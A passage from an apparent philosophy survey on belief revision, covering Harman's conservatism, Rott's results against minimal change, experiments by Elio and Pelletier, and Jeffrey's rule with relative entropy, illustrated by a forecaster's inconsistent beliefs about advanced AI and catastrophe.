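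The argument begins with a simple inference. Someone who believes P and "if P then Q", and infers Q, gains one new belief, Q, and one new explanation, that Q is true because P and if P then Q. This suggests requiring people to accept no more new beliefs than new explanations. The requirement would stop a person from inferring an arbitrary Q from P alone, since that adds a belief but no explanation.

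It soon proved difficult to decide which beliefs and explanations to count. Anyone who infers "Q" also comes to accept that her premises imply "Q", so she gains two new beliefs but only one explanation. Harman and colleagues therefore did not count beliefs that need no explanation because they are immediately intelligible. They also had to ban circular explanations, since "Q because Q" would otherwise count as one explanation for one new belief.

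An ordinary case then provided a counterexample to the requirement. Albert tells you that Jack is a philosopher, and you infer that Albert believes this and wants you to know it. You have gained two beliefs but only one explanation, of why Albert spoke, yet the inference is often perfectly reasonable. The requirement could still be met if you had a background belief about why people normally say things, which would explain both new beliefs. But people often make such inferences without any relevant belief about what normally happens.

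Harman and colleagues replaced the requirement with a test of how new beliefs connect to old ones. An explanation passes if its explanatory link is obvious or already accepted, and if you already accept either the thing explained or everything that explains it. The inference about Albert passes because you already accept that he spoke. But several incompatible explanations can pass, and choosing the best still means weighing change against explanatory coherence.

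They left open what to count at that stage. Some propositions and explanations might need more weight than others, and the researchers disagreed among themselves about whether simple counting was likely to fail altogether. Their analysis also covers only adding beliefs. They postponed cases in which somebody gives one up, such as the forecaster's.

### Counting the forecaster's beliefs

She has three explicit beliefs, and giving up any one of them restores consistency with one change. If she also adds the conclusion that then follows, each repair takes two changes, so the three still tie. Counting changes does rule out giving up more than one belief when one would be enough. In this respect, it removes fewer of her beliefs than consolidation, which removes all three when they rank equally.

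The Get Back Principle can break the tie if she remembers her arguments. Suppose she also believes that such AI would pursue goals of its own, and that AI with goals of its own would cause a catastrophe. If she gave up only "if A then C", she could infer it again at once, so she must give up one of these two beliefs as well. She would then give up two beliefs before adding any, or three if she also remembered a second, independent argument. Minimizing the number of changes therefore favors keeping beliefs for which she remembers many arguments. That is sensible up to a point, but a bad argument adds as much to the count as a good one. Giving up a belief that she formed from a single decisive observation, since forgotten, still counts as one change, the same as giving up a guess.

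As with belief bases, the result also depends on how she divides up her beliefs. If she has stored "A and not C" as a single item, dropping it counts as giving up only one belief. Harman could answer that there is a fact about which beliefs she has stored explicitly, but it is hard to see why that fact should bear on whether a catastrophe is likely.

When two revisions change the same number of beliefs, the choice between them depends on explanatory coherence. Feldman complains that Harman does not explain how to judge the coherence of a whole set of beliefs. It might depend on the number of intelligible connections or on the ratio of intelligible to unintelligible ones. If one revised set had twelve intelligible connections and six unintelligible ones, and another had eight and two, the first would be more coherent by number and the second by ratio.

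The choice also depends on what counts as an explanation. Harman and colleagues treat implication as a kind of explanation. Any two of the forecaster's beliefs imply the denial of the third, so each repair gains one connection and the tie remains. If only causal explanations count, dropping "not C" is the better repair, because the arrival of dangerous AI would explain a catastrophe, whereas the absence of a catastrophe would not explain why nobody had built the AI. She would then expect a catastrophe because it would complete a causal explanation, although she has no new evidence for one.

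### Forgotten evidence

Conservatism could settle which belief a person should give up if it favoured one of her beliefs over the others. Harman argues for conservatism mainly on the ground that people forget most of their evidence. In experiments, people keep beliefs after learning that the original source was unreliable, because they no longer remember that the beliefs came from it.

Harman compares two theories of how people ought to revise their beliefs, which he calls the foundations theory and the coherence theory. Under the foundations theory, a person needs a particular reason to keep a belief, so she has to keep track of her reasons. Hardly anyone does, and trying would fill the mind with unnecessary information, so people would have to give up most of their beliefs. Under the coherence theory, she needs a reason only to stop believing something, such as a positive belief that her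 original grounds were no good. Harman prefers the coherence theory because it lets people keep most of their beliefs.

Feldman replies that people often acquire a new justification after losing the old one, an alternative he says Harman has overlooked. Feldman could not remember why he first came to believe that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was generally right about prominent politicians and that nobody had recently corrected him when he mentioned the governor. He contrasts this with believing that it will be sunny next Sunday, when his family has planned a picnic. If he has no weather report and no general reason to trust himself on such matters, he thinks the belief is unjustified, even though nothing has counted against it.

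David Christensen made a similar objection in 1994. He believed that India had more people than the United States but had forgotten where he learned it. He then imagined tossing a coin that lands out of sight and deciding to believe that it came up tails. He can cite no grounds for either belief, so conservatism would appear to let him keep both. Yet only the belief about India is reasonable. Christensen attributes the difference to background beliefs: he thinks he learned the fact from some reliable source, and his family often discussed both countries without anyone contradicting him. He has no such beliefs about the coin. If background beliefs explain why he may keep the belief about India, conservatism isn't needed to explain it.

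Hamid Vahid answered in 2004 that neither example involves forgotten evidence. In the coin example, there was never any evidence to forget. In the India example, Christensen has forgotten only which source his belief came from, and he still remembers that the source was reliable, which is enough to justify the belief. Vahid is right that the two examples do not test Harman's argument directly. But his answer does little to support conservatism, since it also justifies the belief about India by evidence that Christensen still has.

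A defender of Harman could also exclude the coin case, because someone who knows that she guessed has a special reason to stop believing. The picnic case is harder to exclude if the person has no idea how she came to expect sunshine. Vahid explains forgotten evidence without conservatism. On his account, a belief may remain justified because it once had adequate grounds and nothing has since defeated it. The person who forgets those grounds loses only the ability to show that the belief is justified. Whether this explanation works depends on a wider dispute about whether a belief's justification must be something the believer can identify.

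### The same support for all three

Richard Foley raised another objection to generation conservatism in 1983. Suppose a person's evidence for a claim falls just short of what a justified belief requires. If she believes the claim anyway, the belief itself can supply what was missing, so she has made it reasonable by adopting it. Harman's official thesis does not have this consequence, because it permits a person to continue believing and does not treat the belief as new support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if holding a belief were enough to justify it, nobody could lose a justification by forgetting the evidence.

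Kevin McCain defended a more guarded version of conservatism in 2008, partly because he thought it could help to justify beliefs from memory and to answer sceptics. On his account, a person is justified in keeping a belief unless she has better reasons for its denial, or has equally good reasons for its denial and the denial fits her other beliefs at least as well. If she knows of two hypotheses that have equal evidence and fit her other beliefs equally well, she is therefore not justified in believing either, the opposite of Sklar's verdict. Foley's objection has less force against this version when the evidence is evenly balanced, though McCain still allows a belief to be justified with no evidence on either side.

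Later defenders of generation conservatism include Ted Poston. According to Syndicate's discussion of his 2014 book *Reason and Explanation*, Poston argued that beliefs can't gain probability by fitting together unless they already have some. He thought that holding a belief gives it that initial probability.

None of these theses gives the forecaster a reason to keep one of her beliefs over the others. Suppose her evidence gives the three beliefs support of s1, s2 and s3, and holding a belief adds a fixed amount b. The totals are s1 + b, s2 + b and s3 + b, so the order stays the same and any ties remain. To break a tie, b would have to vary between beliefs, perhaps with how long or how firmly she has held each one. Her choice would then depend on that difference rather than on the fact that she holds the belief.

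Harman's thesis gives the same result, since any two of the forecaster's beliefs provide a special reason against the third. On McCain's account, if she has equally good reasons for each belief and for its denial, she loses her justification for all three. This is because each denial follows from her other two beliefs and so fits them better than the belief does. Christensen extended his criticism in 2000, arguing that rational rules should be impartial between a person's own opinions and other people's. The forecaster's difficulty is more basic, because all three conflicting opinions are her own.

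### Why Harman distrusted explicit probabilities

Harman did not intend his rule for credences. *Change in View* treats explicit belief as all-or-nothing for the purposes of reasoning, while allowing that people believe some things more strongly than others. He doubted that people could reason by storing a probability for everything they believe and updating it. Millgram (1991) reconstructs his reasoning in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*. A set of n beliefs can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations. The standard formula appears to need a probability for each combination, so a person with 30 beliefs would need over a billion numbers, and each further belief would double the total.

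Millgram replies that this is only the worst case. Most of what a person believes affects a given claim indirectly, if at all. His beliefs about the corner grocery bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only because the newspaper he buys there might be a forgery. If he is certain enough that it is genuine, he can ignore his beliefs about the grocery. A Bayesian network therefore links each claim only to those that bear on it directly, and stores conditional probabilities for those links alone. If each of 30 claims depends directly on at most two others, 120 numbers are enough.

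Millgram also argues that Harman's own method is probably too hard to compute. If explanatory coherence involves mutual support among beliefs, measuring it probably means working out how reliably each belief supports the others through every possible chain of links. Computer scientists call this the network reliability problem and consider it intractable in general. A computer can easily record the reasons for each belief and drop a belief when its reasons are given up. Millgram can't be certain that measuring coherence is intractable, because Harman never defined coherence exactly and an approximation might be easier to compute. Still, Harman can't reject probabilities for being too hard without showing that his own method is easier.

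The forecaster has only three outcomes to consider. A network that ran from A to C would store P(A), P(C|A), and a zero for the chance of C without A. It would calculate P(C) as 0.18, so she could not enter the conflicting value of 0.06. This would prevent the incoherence, but only by making one of her three repairs in advance.

Harman had another reason for doubt. He suspected that the strength of a belief is a by-product of how a person's beliefs are connected, rather than something she stores. Perhaps she believes P more strongly than Q when it would be harder to stop believing P, because she would have to revise more of her other beliefs. Strength of belief would then be very similar to entrenchment. People would also be unable to reason with their credences, since Harman thought that people can reason only with attitudes they have stored explicitly.

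In *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, Staffel (2012) argues that people do reason with degrees of belief. In one example, Waltraud wants as many of her three friends as possible at her party, and each is free on either Friday or Saturday but not both. Her credence is 0.7 that Franz is free on Saturday, 0.7 that Kunz is free on Friday, and 0.6 that Hinz is free on Saturday. Franz and Kunz favor opposite days equally, so she chooses Saturday because Hinz is more likely to be free then. Staffel also cites a 2001 experiment in which people showed different patterns of brain activity when judging how likely a conclusion was than when judging whether it followed deductively.

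Staffel presents two objections to Harman's account of strength. The first, from Keith Frankish, is that a person can have a credence in something she does not believe. Someone at the races may have a credence of 0.5 that a certain horse will win without believing either that it will or that it won't. Likewise, the forecaster does not believe C, so her credence of 0.06 is not the strength of a belief in C. The second objection is that a lower credence can be harder to change than a higher one. After thousands of rolls of a fair die, a person's credence that the next roll will not be a six is about 0.83, and one more roll will hardly change it. Her credence that a restaurant is open may be 0.9 because a stranger told her so, and a second stranger who disagreed could halve it.

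A probabilistic version of Harman's rule therefore needs information about firmness that the credences do not contain. One could instead treat the forecaster's numbers as outright beliefs about probabilities, such as "the probability of C given A is 0.3", and apply Harman's counting rule to them. The repairs would tie again, because replacing any one of the three numbers drops one belief and adds another. Staffel also warns that credences and beliefs about probabilities are different attitudes, since a person may have a definite credence without being sure what the probability is.

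The count would also leave out how far each number moved. To restore coherence, the forecaster could lower P(A) from 0.6 to 0.45, lower P(C|A) from 0.3 to 0.25, and raise P(C) from 0.06 to 0.1125. By that count, this is three times as large a change as cutting P(A) alone from 0.6 to 0.2. A forecaster who prefers three moderate adjustments to one drastic cut needs to measure how far each credence moves and, if some should move less readily than others, to give each a weight.

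## Theorems and experiments against minimal change, 1996 to 2012

Counting explicit beliefs is a crude measure of change, and AGM theory seemed to offer a better one. The theory's leading writers had long presented minimal change and entrenchment as the ideas behind it. Rott, who had co-written some of those statements, argued in a paper first presented in 1998 that the theory follows neither. He called the two ideas dogmas because people recited them without acting on them. He was criticizing the usual explanation of the theory, and took no position on whether people should be conservative about their beliefs.

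### Why no revision is the smallest

The most literal way to compare two revisions is to list, for each, every sentence it adds to or removes from the old belief set. If one revision's list contains everything on the other's and more, that revision is the larger change. Counting the entries would not help, because belief sets are infinite, but one infinite list can still include another.

Rott proved that this comparison never ranks one revision above another when the new information contradicts the old beliefs. Suppose again that the forecaster believes "A" (AI that outperforms people arrives) and "if A then C" (it causes a catastrophe), concludes C, and then learns "not C". Let X and Y be any two different consistent belief sets that she might move to, both containing "not C". Since they differ, one contains a sentence S that the other lacks. Suppose S is in Y but not in X.

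1. Consider "C or S". She believed this before, because she believed C. Y contains it too, because Y contains S. But X cannot contain it, since X contains "not C", and the two together would imply S. So X differs from her old beliefs on this sentence, and Y does not.
2. Now consider "S and not C". She did not believe this before, because her beliefs were consistent and included C. X does not contain it either, because X lacks S. But Y contains both parts, so Y differs from her old beliefs on this sentence, and X does not.

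Each list has an entry that the other lacks, so neither includes the other. The proof assumes only that she believed C and then learned that it was false, so it works for any contradiction.

Suppose that Y keeps "A", while X contains only "not C" and its consequences. If the forecaster moves to X, she loses "A or C", which Y keeps. If she moves to Y, she gains the belief that such AI arrives and causes no catastrophe, which X does not contain. So on this measure, forgetting everything except "not C" and its consequences is no larger a change than keeping "A". Rott calls this kind of revision amnesic. Jin and Thielscher (2006) point out in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* that amnesic revision satisfies all the AGM postulates for revision. The postulates therefore do not protect old beliefs once new information contradicts them.

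Rott's proof rules out only this way of comparing changes. One could instead assign a numerical distance to every pair of belief sets and move to the nearest set that contains the new information. Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, reports that nobody had designed a generally satisfactory distance. He suggests that equally rational people might each have their own, which would make the smallest change differ from person to person.

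### Weighing losses against gains

A defender of minimal change could ignore new beliefs and compare only what a person gives up during contraction. A contraction that keeps everything another keeps and more is then clearly the smaller loss, but this advantage does not carry over to the revision as a whole. A forecaster who keeps "A" while giving up C, and then adds "not C", acquires the belief that such AI will arrive without a catastrophe. Rott sees no reason to say that she is now closer to her old opinions than if she had given up "A" as well, because keeping "A" has led her to new beliefs.

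Schulte (2001), in *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, treats beliefs lost and beliefs gained as two separate changes to minimize. He borrows the Pareto principle from decision theory, under which one should reject an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. A revision is Pareto-minimal if no other way of accepting the new information would reduce either the losses or the gains without increasing the other.

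In his example, a cognitive scientist believes that if SOAR, an AI system, is not intelligent, then no machine is. She has no opinion on whether any machine is intelligent. Then she learns that SOAR is not intelligent. She could keep all her old beliefs, including the conditional, and conclude that no machine is intelligent. Or she could drop the conditional and add only what she has learned. Both revisions are Pareto-minimal. AGM theory requires the first, because the new information is consistent with what she believed.

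The principle gives little guidance, and none when new information contradicts old beliefs. Schulte proved that a revision is Pareto-minimal exactly when it contains the new information, changes nothing if the person already believed that information, and contains nothing that does not follow from her old beliefs and the new information together. When the forecaster, who believes C, learns "not C", the second condition does not apply, and the third excludes nothing, because every sentence follows from the contradiction between C and "not C". Every belief set containing "not C" therefore meets all three conditions, which is Rott's result again.

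One could break the deadlock by treating any loss of belief as worse than any gain. Schulte showed that when a person who does this learns something that contradicts their beliefs, they must end up either with inconsistent beliefs or with an opinion on every question. In the second case, the forecaster would again have a firm view on whether it will rain in Paris on New Year's Day 2050.

Rott also considered the defence that only the loss of true beliefs should count, since false ones are not worth keeping. He found that a revision can minimize this loss only if it also leaves the person with an opinion on every question. Moreover, anyone who is not omniscient loses some true beliefs when correcting a false one. Suppose that in fact such AI will arrive without a catastrophe and it will rain in Paris that day. When the forecaster replaces "C" with "not C" and keeps "A", everything she then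 believes is true. But she has lost the true belief "C or it rains", which she had held only because she believed "C".

Few people would miss that sentence. Much the same could be said of the sentences in Rott's first proof, such as "C or S", which the forecaster believes only because they follow from something else. Belief bases leave out such consequences, which removes the deadlock. Schulte showed that a person with a belief base can minimize losses and gains together by removing just enough basic beliefs to make the rest consistent with the new information, and adding only that information. If the forecaster's base contains "A" and "if A then C", she should give up only one of them when she learns "not C", because giving up both would increase her losses without reducing her gains.

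For belief bases, minimal change still works as a rule against giving up beliefs needlessly. This rule is stricter than AGM theory, under which a person gives up both beliefs if they rank equally. But the rule still does not determine which of the two to give up.

### When the firmer belief has to go

Rott's second result concerns the rule that a person should give up her least entrenched belief. He found that when two beliefs together contradict new information, a person following AGM theory may have to keep the one she holds less firmly.

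The forecaster's example shows this if C now means a catastrophe caused by any kind of AI, including systems much weaker than those in A, so that C could be true even if A is false. Suppose she ranks her beliefs as follows, with a higher number meaning a firmer belief.

| Belief | Rank | What happens when she gives up C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | She keeps it |
| If A then C | 2 | She gives it up |
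| C | 2 | She gives it up |
| A or C | 3 | She keeps it |

The ranking is legitimate because C still ranks level with the lower of "A or C" and "if A then C". Under the 1988 rule, she keeps A because "C or A" ranks above C. She gives up "if A then C" because "C or (if A then C)" is equivalent to it and so ranks only level with C. She has therefore kept the less firmly held of the two beliefs that led her to expect a catastrophe.

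Her reasoning is sensible. "A" ranks low because she can easily imagine weaker AI causing a catastrophe while more capable AI never arrives. Learning "not C" rules that possibility out, and since her firmest belief is that at least one of A and C is true, A follows. How firmly she holds a belief in general may differ from how firmly she should hold it given what she has just learned.

According to Rott's general theorem, some pair of beliefs like this exists in almost every interesting revision. The theorem requires only that the person keep something besides the new information and its consequences, and that the belief contradicted by the new information not be among her least entrenched. The pair may consist of rather artificial sentences, but "compare the conflicting beliefs and drop the weaker one" is still a bad summary of what AGM theory requires.

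The forecaster can safely use the summary in her original case. There, C implied A, so "A" and "if A then C" together were equivalent to C. Rott notes that the definition of entrenchment then guarantees that she gives up the lower-ranked of the two beliefs.

A defender of minimal change could appeal instead to the theorems behind the theory. These show that a person who satisfies the AGM postulates always revises as if she had ordered all the possibilities by plausibility and then moved to the most plausible ones that fit the new information, which is a kind of minimizing. Rott accepts the mathematics but doubts that the ordering measures change, since nothing in the theorems gives it that meaning. He adds that when several possibilities tie, the theory requires a person to leave all of them open, even if she loses more beliefs as a result. It puts treating equally plausible possibilities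 alike ahead of keeping losses small.

### Revising more than once

Sophia heard a weather forecast on Monday and saw it fail on Tuesday. AGM theory does not specify what ranking she should use for her second revision. One remedy is to treat the ranking as part of her belief state and revise it too. She can then apply minimal change to the ranking itself, altering it as little as possible. Craig Boutilier proposed a method of this kind, called natural revision, in 1993.

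Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl gave an example in which natural revision goes wrong, as Jin and Thielscher report. We see a strange animal that appears to be a bird. When it comes closer, we see that it is red. Then an expert examines it and concludes that it is not a bird. We should surely still believe that it is red, since the expert's verdict has nothing to do with its colour. But under natural revision, we have to give that belief up.

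The reason is that when we learn that the animal is red, we move the most plausible red possibility to the top of the ranking and leave all the others in their previous order. The table shows the result, with 1 for the most plausible possibilities.

| Possibility | Before we see the colour | After we see that it is red |
|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 1 | 1 |
| Bird of another colour | 1 | 2 |
| Red animal, not a bird | 2 | 3 |
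| Animal of another colour, not a bird | 2 | 3 |

When the expert rules out both kinds of bird, the last two possibilities remain and are still tied, so we have no opinion about the colour, as though we had never seen it. Similarly, a forecaster who came to believe "A", and then learned that inspectors can recognize dangerous AI before anyone releases it, would give up the belief about the inspectors on hearing that "A" was false.

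Natural revision can also make someone keep old beliefs for too long. In an example of Rott's, someone believes that Barney is either French or Flemish. She learns that he is not French, concludes that he is Flemish, and then learns that he is not Flemish. She should presumably doubt her original belief. Instead, natural revision has her keep it, drop what she learned first, and conclude that Barney is French. Each new piece of information enters the ranking at the lowest level that lets her accept it, so it is the first thing she gives up in the next conflict.

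Darwiche and Pearl proposed four further postulates for repeated revision. They require that new information should not change the order of plausibility between two possibilities that both fit it, or between two that both conflict with it. A possibility that fits the information also should not become less plausible relative to one that conflicts with it. Natural revision satisfies all four postulates, so they do not guarantee that we keep our belief about the animal's colour. Jin and Thielscher therefore add a postulate of Independence. If a possibility that fits the new information was at least as plausible as one that conflicts with it, the first must become more plausible than the second. Seeing that the animal is red would then place "red, not a bird" above "another colour, not a bird", and we would still believe that it is red after hearing from the expert.

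Lexicographic revision is the opposite extreme from natural revision. It ranks every possibility that fits the new information above every one that does not. It also preserves the belief about the animal's colour, so of the three changes to the ranking, only the smallest gives the wrong answer in the bird example. Jin and Thielscher think lexicographic revision suits only a person who has full confidence in whatever she learned last.

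The second of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates is still disputed. In a counterexample from Konieczny and Pérez, someone with no opinion about an electric circuit learns that its adder and multiplier both work, and then that the adder does not. It seems she should still believe that the multiplier works. But a broken adder contradicts her first message whether or not the multiplier works, so under the postulate that message can't make either possibility more plausible to her, and she ends up with no opinion about the multiplier. If she had learned about the two parts in separate messages, Independence would have let her keep her trust in the multiplier. The outcome depends on how the information was divided up, as it does with belief bases.

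Richer states of belief supply the second ranking that Sophia lacked, but the best-behaved methods depart from minimal change by altering the ranking more than they have to. The forecaster must also still supply the first ranking herself.

### What people give up in experiments

Quine had described minimal disturbance as a natural tendency. In *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, Elio and Pelletier (1997) ran five experiments with students at the University of Alberta to test whether people have this tendency and whether they hold on to conditionals or to particular facts. A scientist, for example, might throw out an odd measurement to save a law or correct the law to fit the measurement.

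In the first experiment, 120 students each solved two problems. Both began with a conditional, "if p then q". One added the fact p and the conclusion q, and the other added the fact "not q" and the conclusion "not p". New information then contradicted the conclusion, and the students chose one of three ways to restore consistency. For half of the students, the problems used letters and nonsense words, and for the other half they used science fiction. In one story, any ancient ruin with a force field has inhabitants called Pylons, and the tallest ruin has no Pylons, so it has no force field. The students then learned that it does have one.

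| Starting fact and wording | Gave up the fact | Gave up the conditional | Gave up the conditional and became unsure of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, in symbols | 25% | 37% | 38% |
| p, in a story | 14% | 58% | 29% |
| Not q, in symbols | 33% | 28% | 38% |
| Not q, in a story | 17% | 29% | 54% |

Most students gave up the conditional, especially when they read a story. Two of the three options involved giving it up, so students who picked at random would have done so 67% of the time. The symbolic versions therefore give weaker evidence of a preference than the story versions. On the symbolic version of the second problem, 66% gave up the conditional. On the story versions, 87% and 83% did, well above chance.

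The third experiment provides better evidence, because one of its problems had only two options. Thirty-five students read everyday stories, such as one about a university photography club. In the story, if the club receives student fees and charges membership dues, it admits non-students. The club does both, but its by-laws turn out to exclude non-students. Across the versions of this problem, 82% of the choices rejected the conditional and kept the facts. It made no difference whether the students read the conclusion or had to draw it themselves.

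Another problem in the same experiment used two linked conditionals, c implies h and h implies m. The students began with c and then learned that h was false. Nothing they had learned contradicted m, so the smaller change would have been to keep believing it. But in 81% of the choices, they became uncertain about m. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people may attend more to which beliefs depend on which than to how many they change. This is some evidence against Harman's view that people seldom keep track of their reasons, though here the students had the reasons on the page in front of them.

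Students also tended to become uncertain about more than they had to. In the second experiment, 43 students chose from five options, including one that marked both the conditional and the fact as uncertain. On the problem that began with "not q", 44% chose that option, although doubting just one would have been enough.

### Four definitions of a small change

Elio and Pelletier's last two experiments tested four exact definitions of minimal change, which computer scientists had proposed in the 1980s. All four compare complete descriptions of how things might be by looking at the facts on which they differ. Under Mukesh Dalal's definition, the simplest, a person should choose the description that fits the new information and differs on the fewest facts from some description that fitted her old beliefs.

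Suppose someone believes that p, q, r and s are either all true or all false. She then learns that p is true and that r and s are false, but learns nothing about q. If q is false, only p differs from the "all false" description. If q is true, two facts differ from each of the original descriptions. Dalal's definition minimizes the number of differences, so under it she should conclude that q is false. The other three definitions leave q open here, and they disagree with one another on other problems.

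In the fourth experiment, the 120 students from the first experiment solved five such problems with two options each. Only 6% followed Dalal's definition on the problem just described. Elio and Pelletier report that virtually no student's five answers all matched any one of the four definitions, but their own figures cast doubt on this. They say that Weber's definition predicts the second option every time, and between 78% and 94% of students chose that option on each problem, so at least 39% must have chosen it on all five.

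That agreement might have meant little, because the second option generally repeated the new information. Elio and Pelletier worried about this, so in the fifth experiment they gave 43 students two more options for each problem. Support for Weber's definition then mostly disappeared. On one problem, the students began by believing that p, q and r were all true. They then learned that either p was false and q and r were true, or p was true and q and r were false. Dalal's definition favours the first possibility, which changes one fact instead of two, but only 21% chose it. Another 26% kept both possibilities open, as Weber's definition requires. The most common answer, given by 46%, was to mark all three sentences as uncertain.

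In a companion problem, students began by believing that all three sentences were false and then received the same new information. The smaller change was now the second possibility, with p true and the others false. 7% chose it, while 23% chose the larger change. About a fifth of the students in both problems thus chose the description with two true sentences, whether or not it was the smaller change. They may have preferred sentences without negations, though the difference between the two problems was only marginally significant.

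None of these definitions was meant as a psychological theory. The students also chose from a list instead of writing their own answers, and they had only agreed to treat the sentences as true. People may behave differently with beliefs they have formed themselves.

### Plausibility, explanations and sources

Later studies paid more attention to what the sentences were about. In a 1997 follow-up, Elio found that people's willingness to give up a conditional depended on whether it stated a causal relation, a promise or a definition. Politzer and Carles (2001), in *Belief Revision and Uncertain Reasoning*, used the same kind of problem as Elio and Pelletier and argued that entrenchment depends mainly on content. In their experiments, people's prior confidence in a premise strongly affected whether they gave it up.

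Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi (2004), in *Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency*, argued that people also try to explain how the conflict came about. In one of their examples, a gun is supposed to fire if someone pulls the trigger, but someone pulls it and nothing happens. People tended to judge "somebody unloaded the gun and there were no bullets in it" more probable than either claim alone. This is a mistake, because two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone. It also shows that people will go beyond a minimal change to get a good explanation. Walsh and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Changing Your Mind*, likewise argued that people's explanation of an inconsistency guides which belief they revise.

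In *The Effects of Source Trustworthiness and Inference Type on Human Belief Revision*, Wolf, Rieger and Knauff (2012) varied the trustworthiness of the people who supplied the conflicting statements. Participants tended to keep what the more trustworthy source had told them, which is how Pollock and Gillies thought a listener should treat Jones and Smith.

### From what people do to what they should do

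These experiments cannot refute a rule about how people ought to revise their beliefs, because what people commonly do can be mistaken. The students who marked all three sentences as uncertain threw away information they had just accepted, that p and q could not both be true. The judgments about the gun violated a law of probability.

The results do count against defending the rules as a description of ordinary good sense. Elio and Pelletier observe that computer scientists sometimes appeal to human rationality when they argue for a particular model of belief, even though they are not trying to describe people. That argument is much weaker if people regularly make larger changes than the model prescribes. Someone who bases entrenchment on a person's own dispositions also needs facts about those dispositions, but an average over 120 students does not provide one forecaster's ranking of beliefs.

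Experiments can also be useful by drawing attention to reasons that one can then judge on their merits. People may reject the conditional because they treat it as a generalization, which a single exception can refute without casting doubt on what someone has observed. This is often a good reason, but it is weaker when the observation might be a mistake and a lot of other evidence supports the generalization.

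The forecaster would be doing what most of the students did if she gave up "if A then C" and expected harmless AI. But the students' particular facts were already known to somebody in the story, as the photography club's income was. "A" is a prediction about the rest of the century, so it can't count as the observation in her case. Her conditional also doesn't summarize many past cases.

She might learn more from what Elio and Pelletier say about repairing a conditional. They think adding an exception is often better than merely becoming less confident, because a less confident person still doesn't know when to rely on the conditional. The forecaster could replace "if A then C" with "if A then C, unless inspectors can recognize dangerous AI before anyone releases it". She could then investigate whether inspectors can do this, and the answer could help her work out which belief was wrong.

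## Minimal change when credences start out coherent, 1965 to 2016

Philosophers first worked out a probabilistic version of minimal change for people who have coherent credences and then learn something. So suppose the forecaster has already made her credences coherent by lowering the conditional credence, one of her three repairs. If A is the arrival of AI that outperforms people at nearly all work and C is a catastrophe caused by it, she now has P(A) = 0.6, P(C|A) = 0.10 and P(C) = 0.06.

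### Conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule

Under conditionalization, a person who becomes certain of some claim E, and learns nothing more, updates her credence in any claim H by the formula

new P(H) = P(H|E).

*Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, describes how, in such a change, credences in outcomes that conflict with E drop to zero and the other credences grow while keeping their ratios. The forecaster starts with a credence of 0.54 in harmless AI and 0.06 in a catastrophe, a ratio of nine to one. If she learns that someone has built such AI, these rise to 0.90 and 0.10, and the ratio stays the same.

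The chapter also reviews a betting argument that David Lewis devised. If a person does not update by conditionalization, a bookmaker can offer her bets before and after she learns something, each fair by her credences at the time, that together guarantee her a loss. Critics object that she need not think the whole package fair, since she judged its parts by two different sets of credences. At most, the argument shows that she should plan to conditionalize. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace later defended the same plan on grounds of accuracy, and neither argument depends on changes being small.

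In 1965, Richard Jeffrey pointed out that people often learn something without becoming certain of anything. Someone who looks at a cloth in dim light may become more confident that it is green while still thinking that it could be blue or even purple. Jeffrey's rule covers such cases. If an experience changes a person's credence in E, then

new P(H) = P(H|E) × new P(E) + P(H|not E) × new P(not E).

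If the experience bears on more than two possibilities, such as three colours, the formula has one term for each. When the new credence in E is 1, the second term disappears and the rule reduces to conditionalization.

Suppose the forecaster reads about rapid technical progress and raises P(A) to 0.9. C is impossible without A, so the second term is zero, and her new P(C) is 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Jeffrey's rule leaves P(C|A) at 0.10. In general, it preserves every credence conditional on E or on its negation, a property called rigidity. But if the article also described safety measures failing in tests, she would have a reason to raise P(C|A), and she should not apply the rule as if only P(A) had changed.

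### Measuring the change

She could instead keep P(C) at 0.06 and let the conditional credence fall to 0.06 / 0.9, or about 0.067. Each option changes two of her three stated numbers, so she can't choose between them by counting changes.

Relative entropy can. It measures how far a new set of credences is from an old one. For each outcome, one multiplies the new credence by the logarithm of the new credence divided by the old, and then adds up the results:

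relative entropy = sum of new P × log(new P / old P).

The total is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the two options compare as follows.

| | Before | Jeffrey's rule | P(C) held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such AI | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Such AI, no catastrophe | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Catastrophe | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| C given A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
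| Relative entropy | | 0.226 | 0.233 |

Jeffrey's rule gives the smaller change, and no other coherent credences with P(A) = 0.9 are closer to the original ones. This is because relative entropy is the sum of two parts. The first comes from moving P(A) from 0.6 to 0.9, and is 0.226 for every option. The second is the relative entropy for the credences conditional on A, multiplied by the new P(A), plus the corresponding amount for "not A". Jeffrey's rule leaves these conditional credences unchanged, so the second part is zero. Holding P(C) fixed makes it about 0.006.

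Peter Williams argued in 1980 that minimizing relative entropy is the correct general principle for changing credences, and Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell published further results on minimization in 1982. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) summarizes the case for the principle. The principle agrees with conditionalization when a person becomes certain of something, and with Jeffrey's rule when she learns new probabilities for a list of possibilities. It also amounts to a rule against jumping to conclusions if relative entropy is a good measure of information, an assumption van Fraassen considered the weak point.

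Other measures give different results. The variation distance, for example, is the largest change in the person's credence in any claim. By this measure, both of the forecaster's options score 0.30, because P(A) changes by that much and no other credence changes by more. Every other option that puts P(C) between 0.06 and 0.36 also scores 0.30. Jeffrey's rule still minimizes the change, but it ties with options that make a catastrophe six times as likely as before.

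The usual argument for preferring relative entropy is that, given certain axioms, minimizing it is the only reasonable way to update wherever the method applies. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) reports that several theorists have argued this. In *Probability Update* (2013, first appeared in 1997), Grove and Halpern find the axioms plausible but not compelling.

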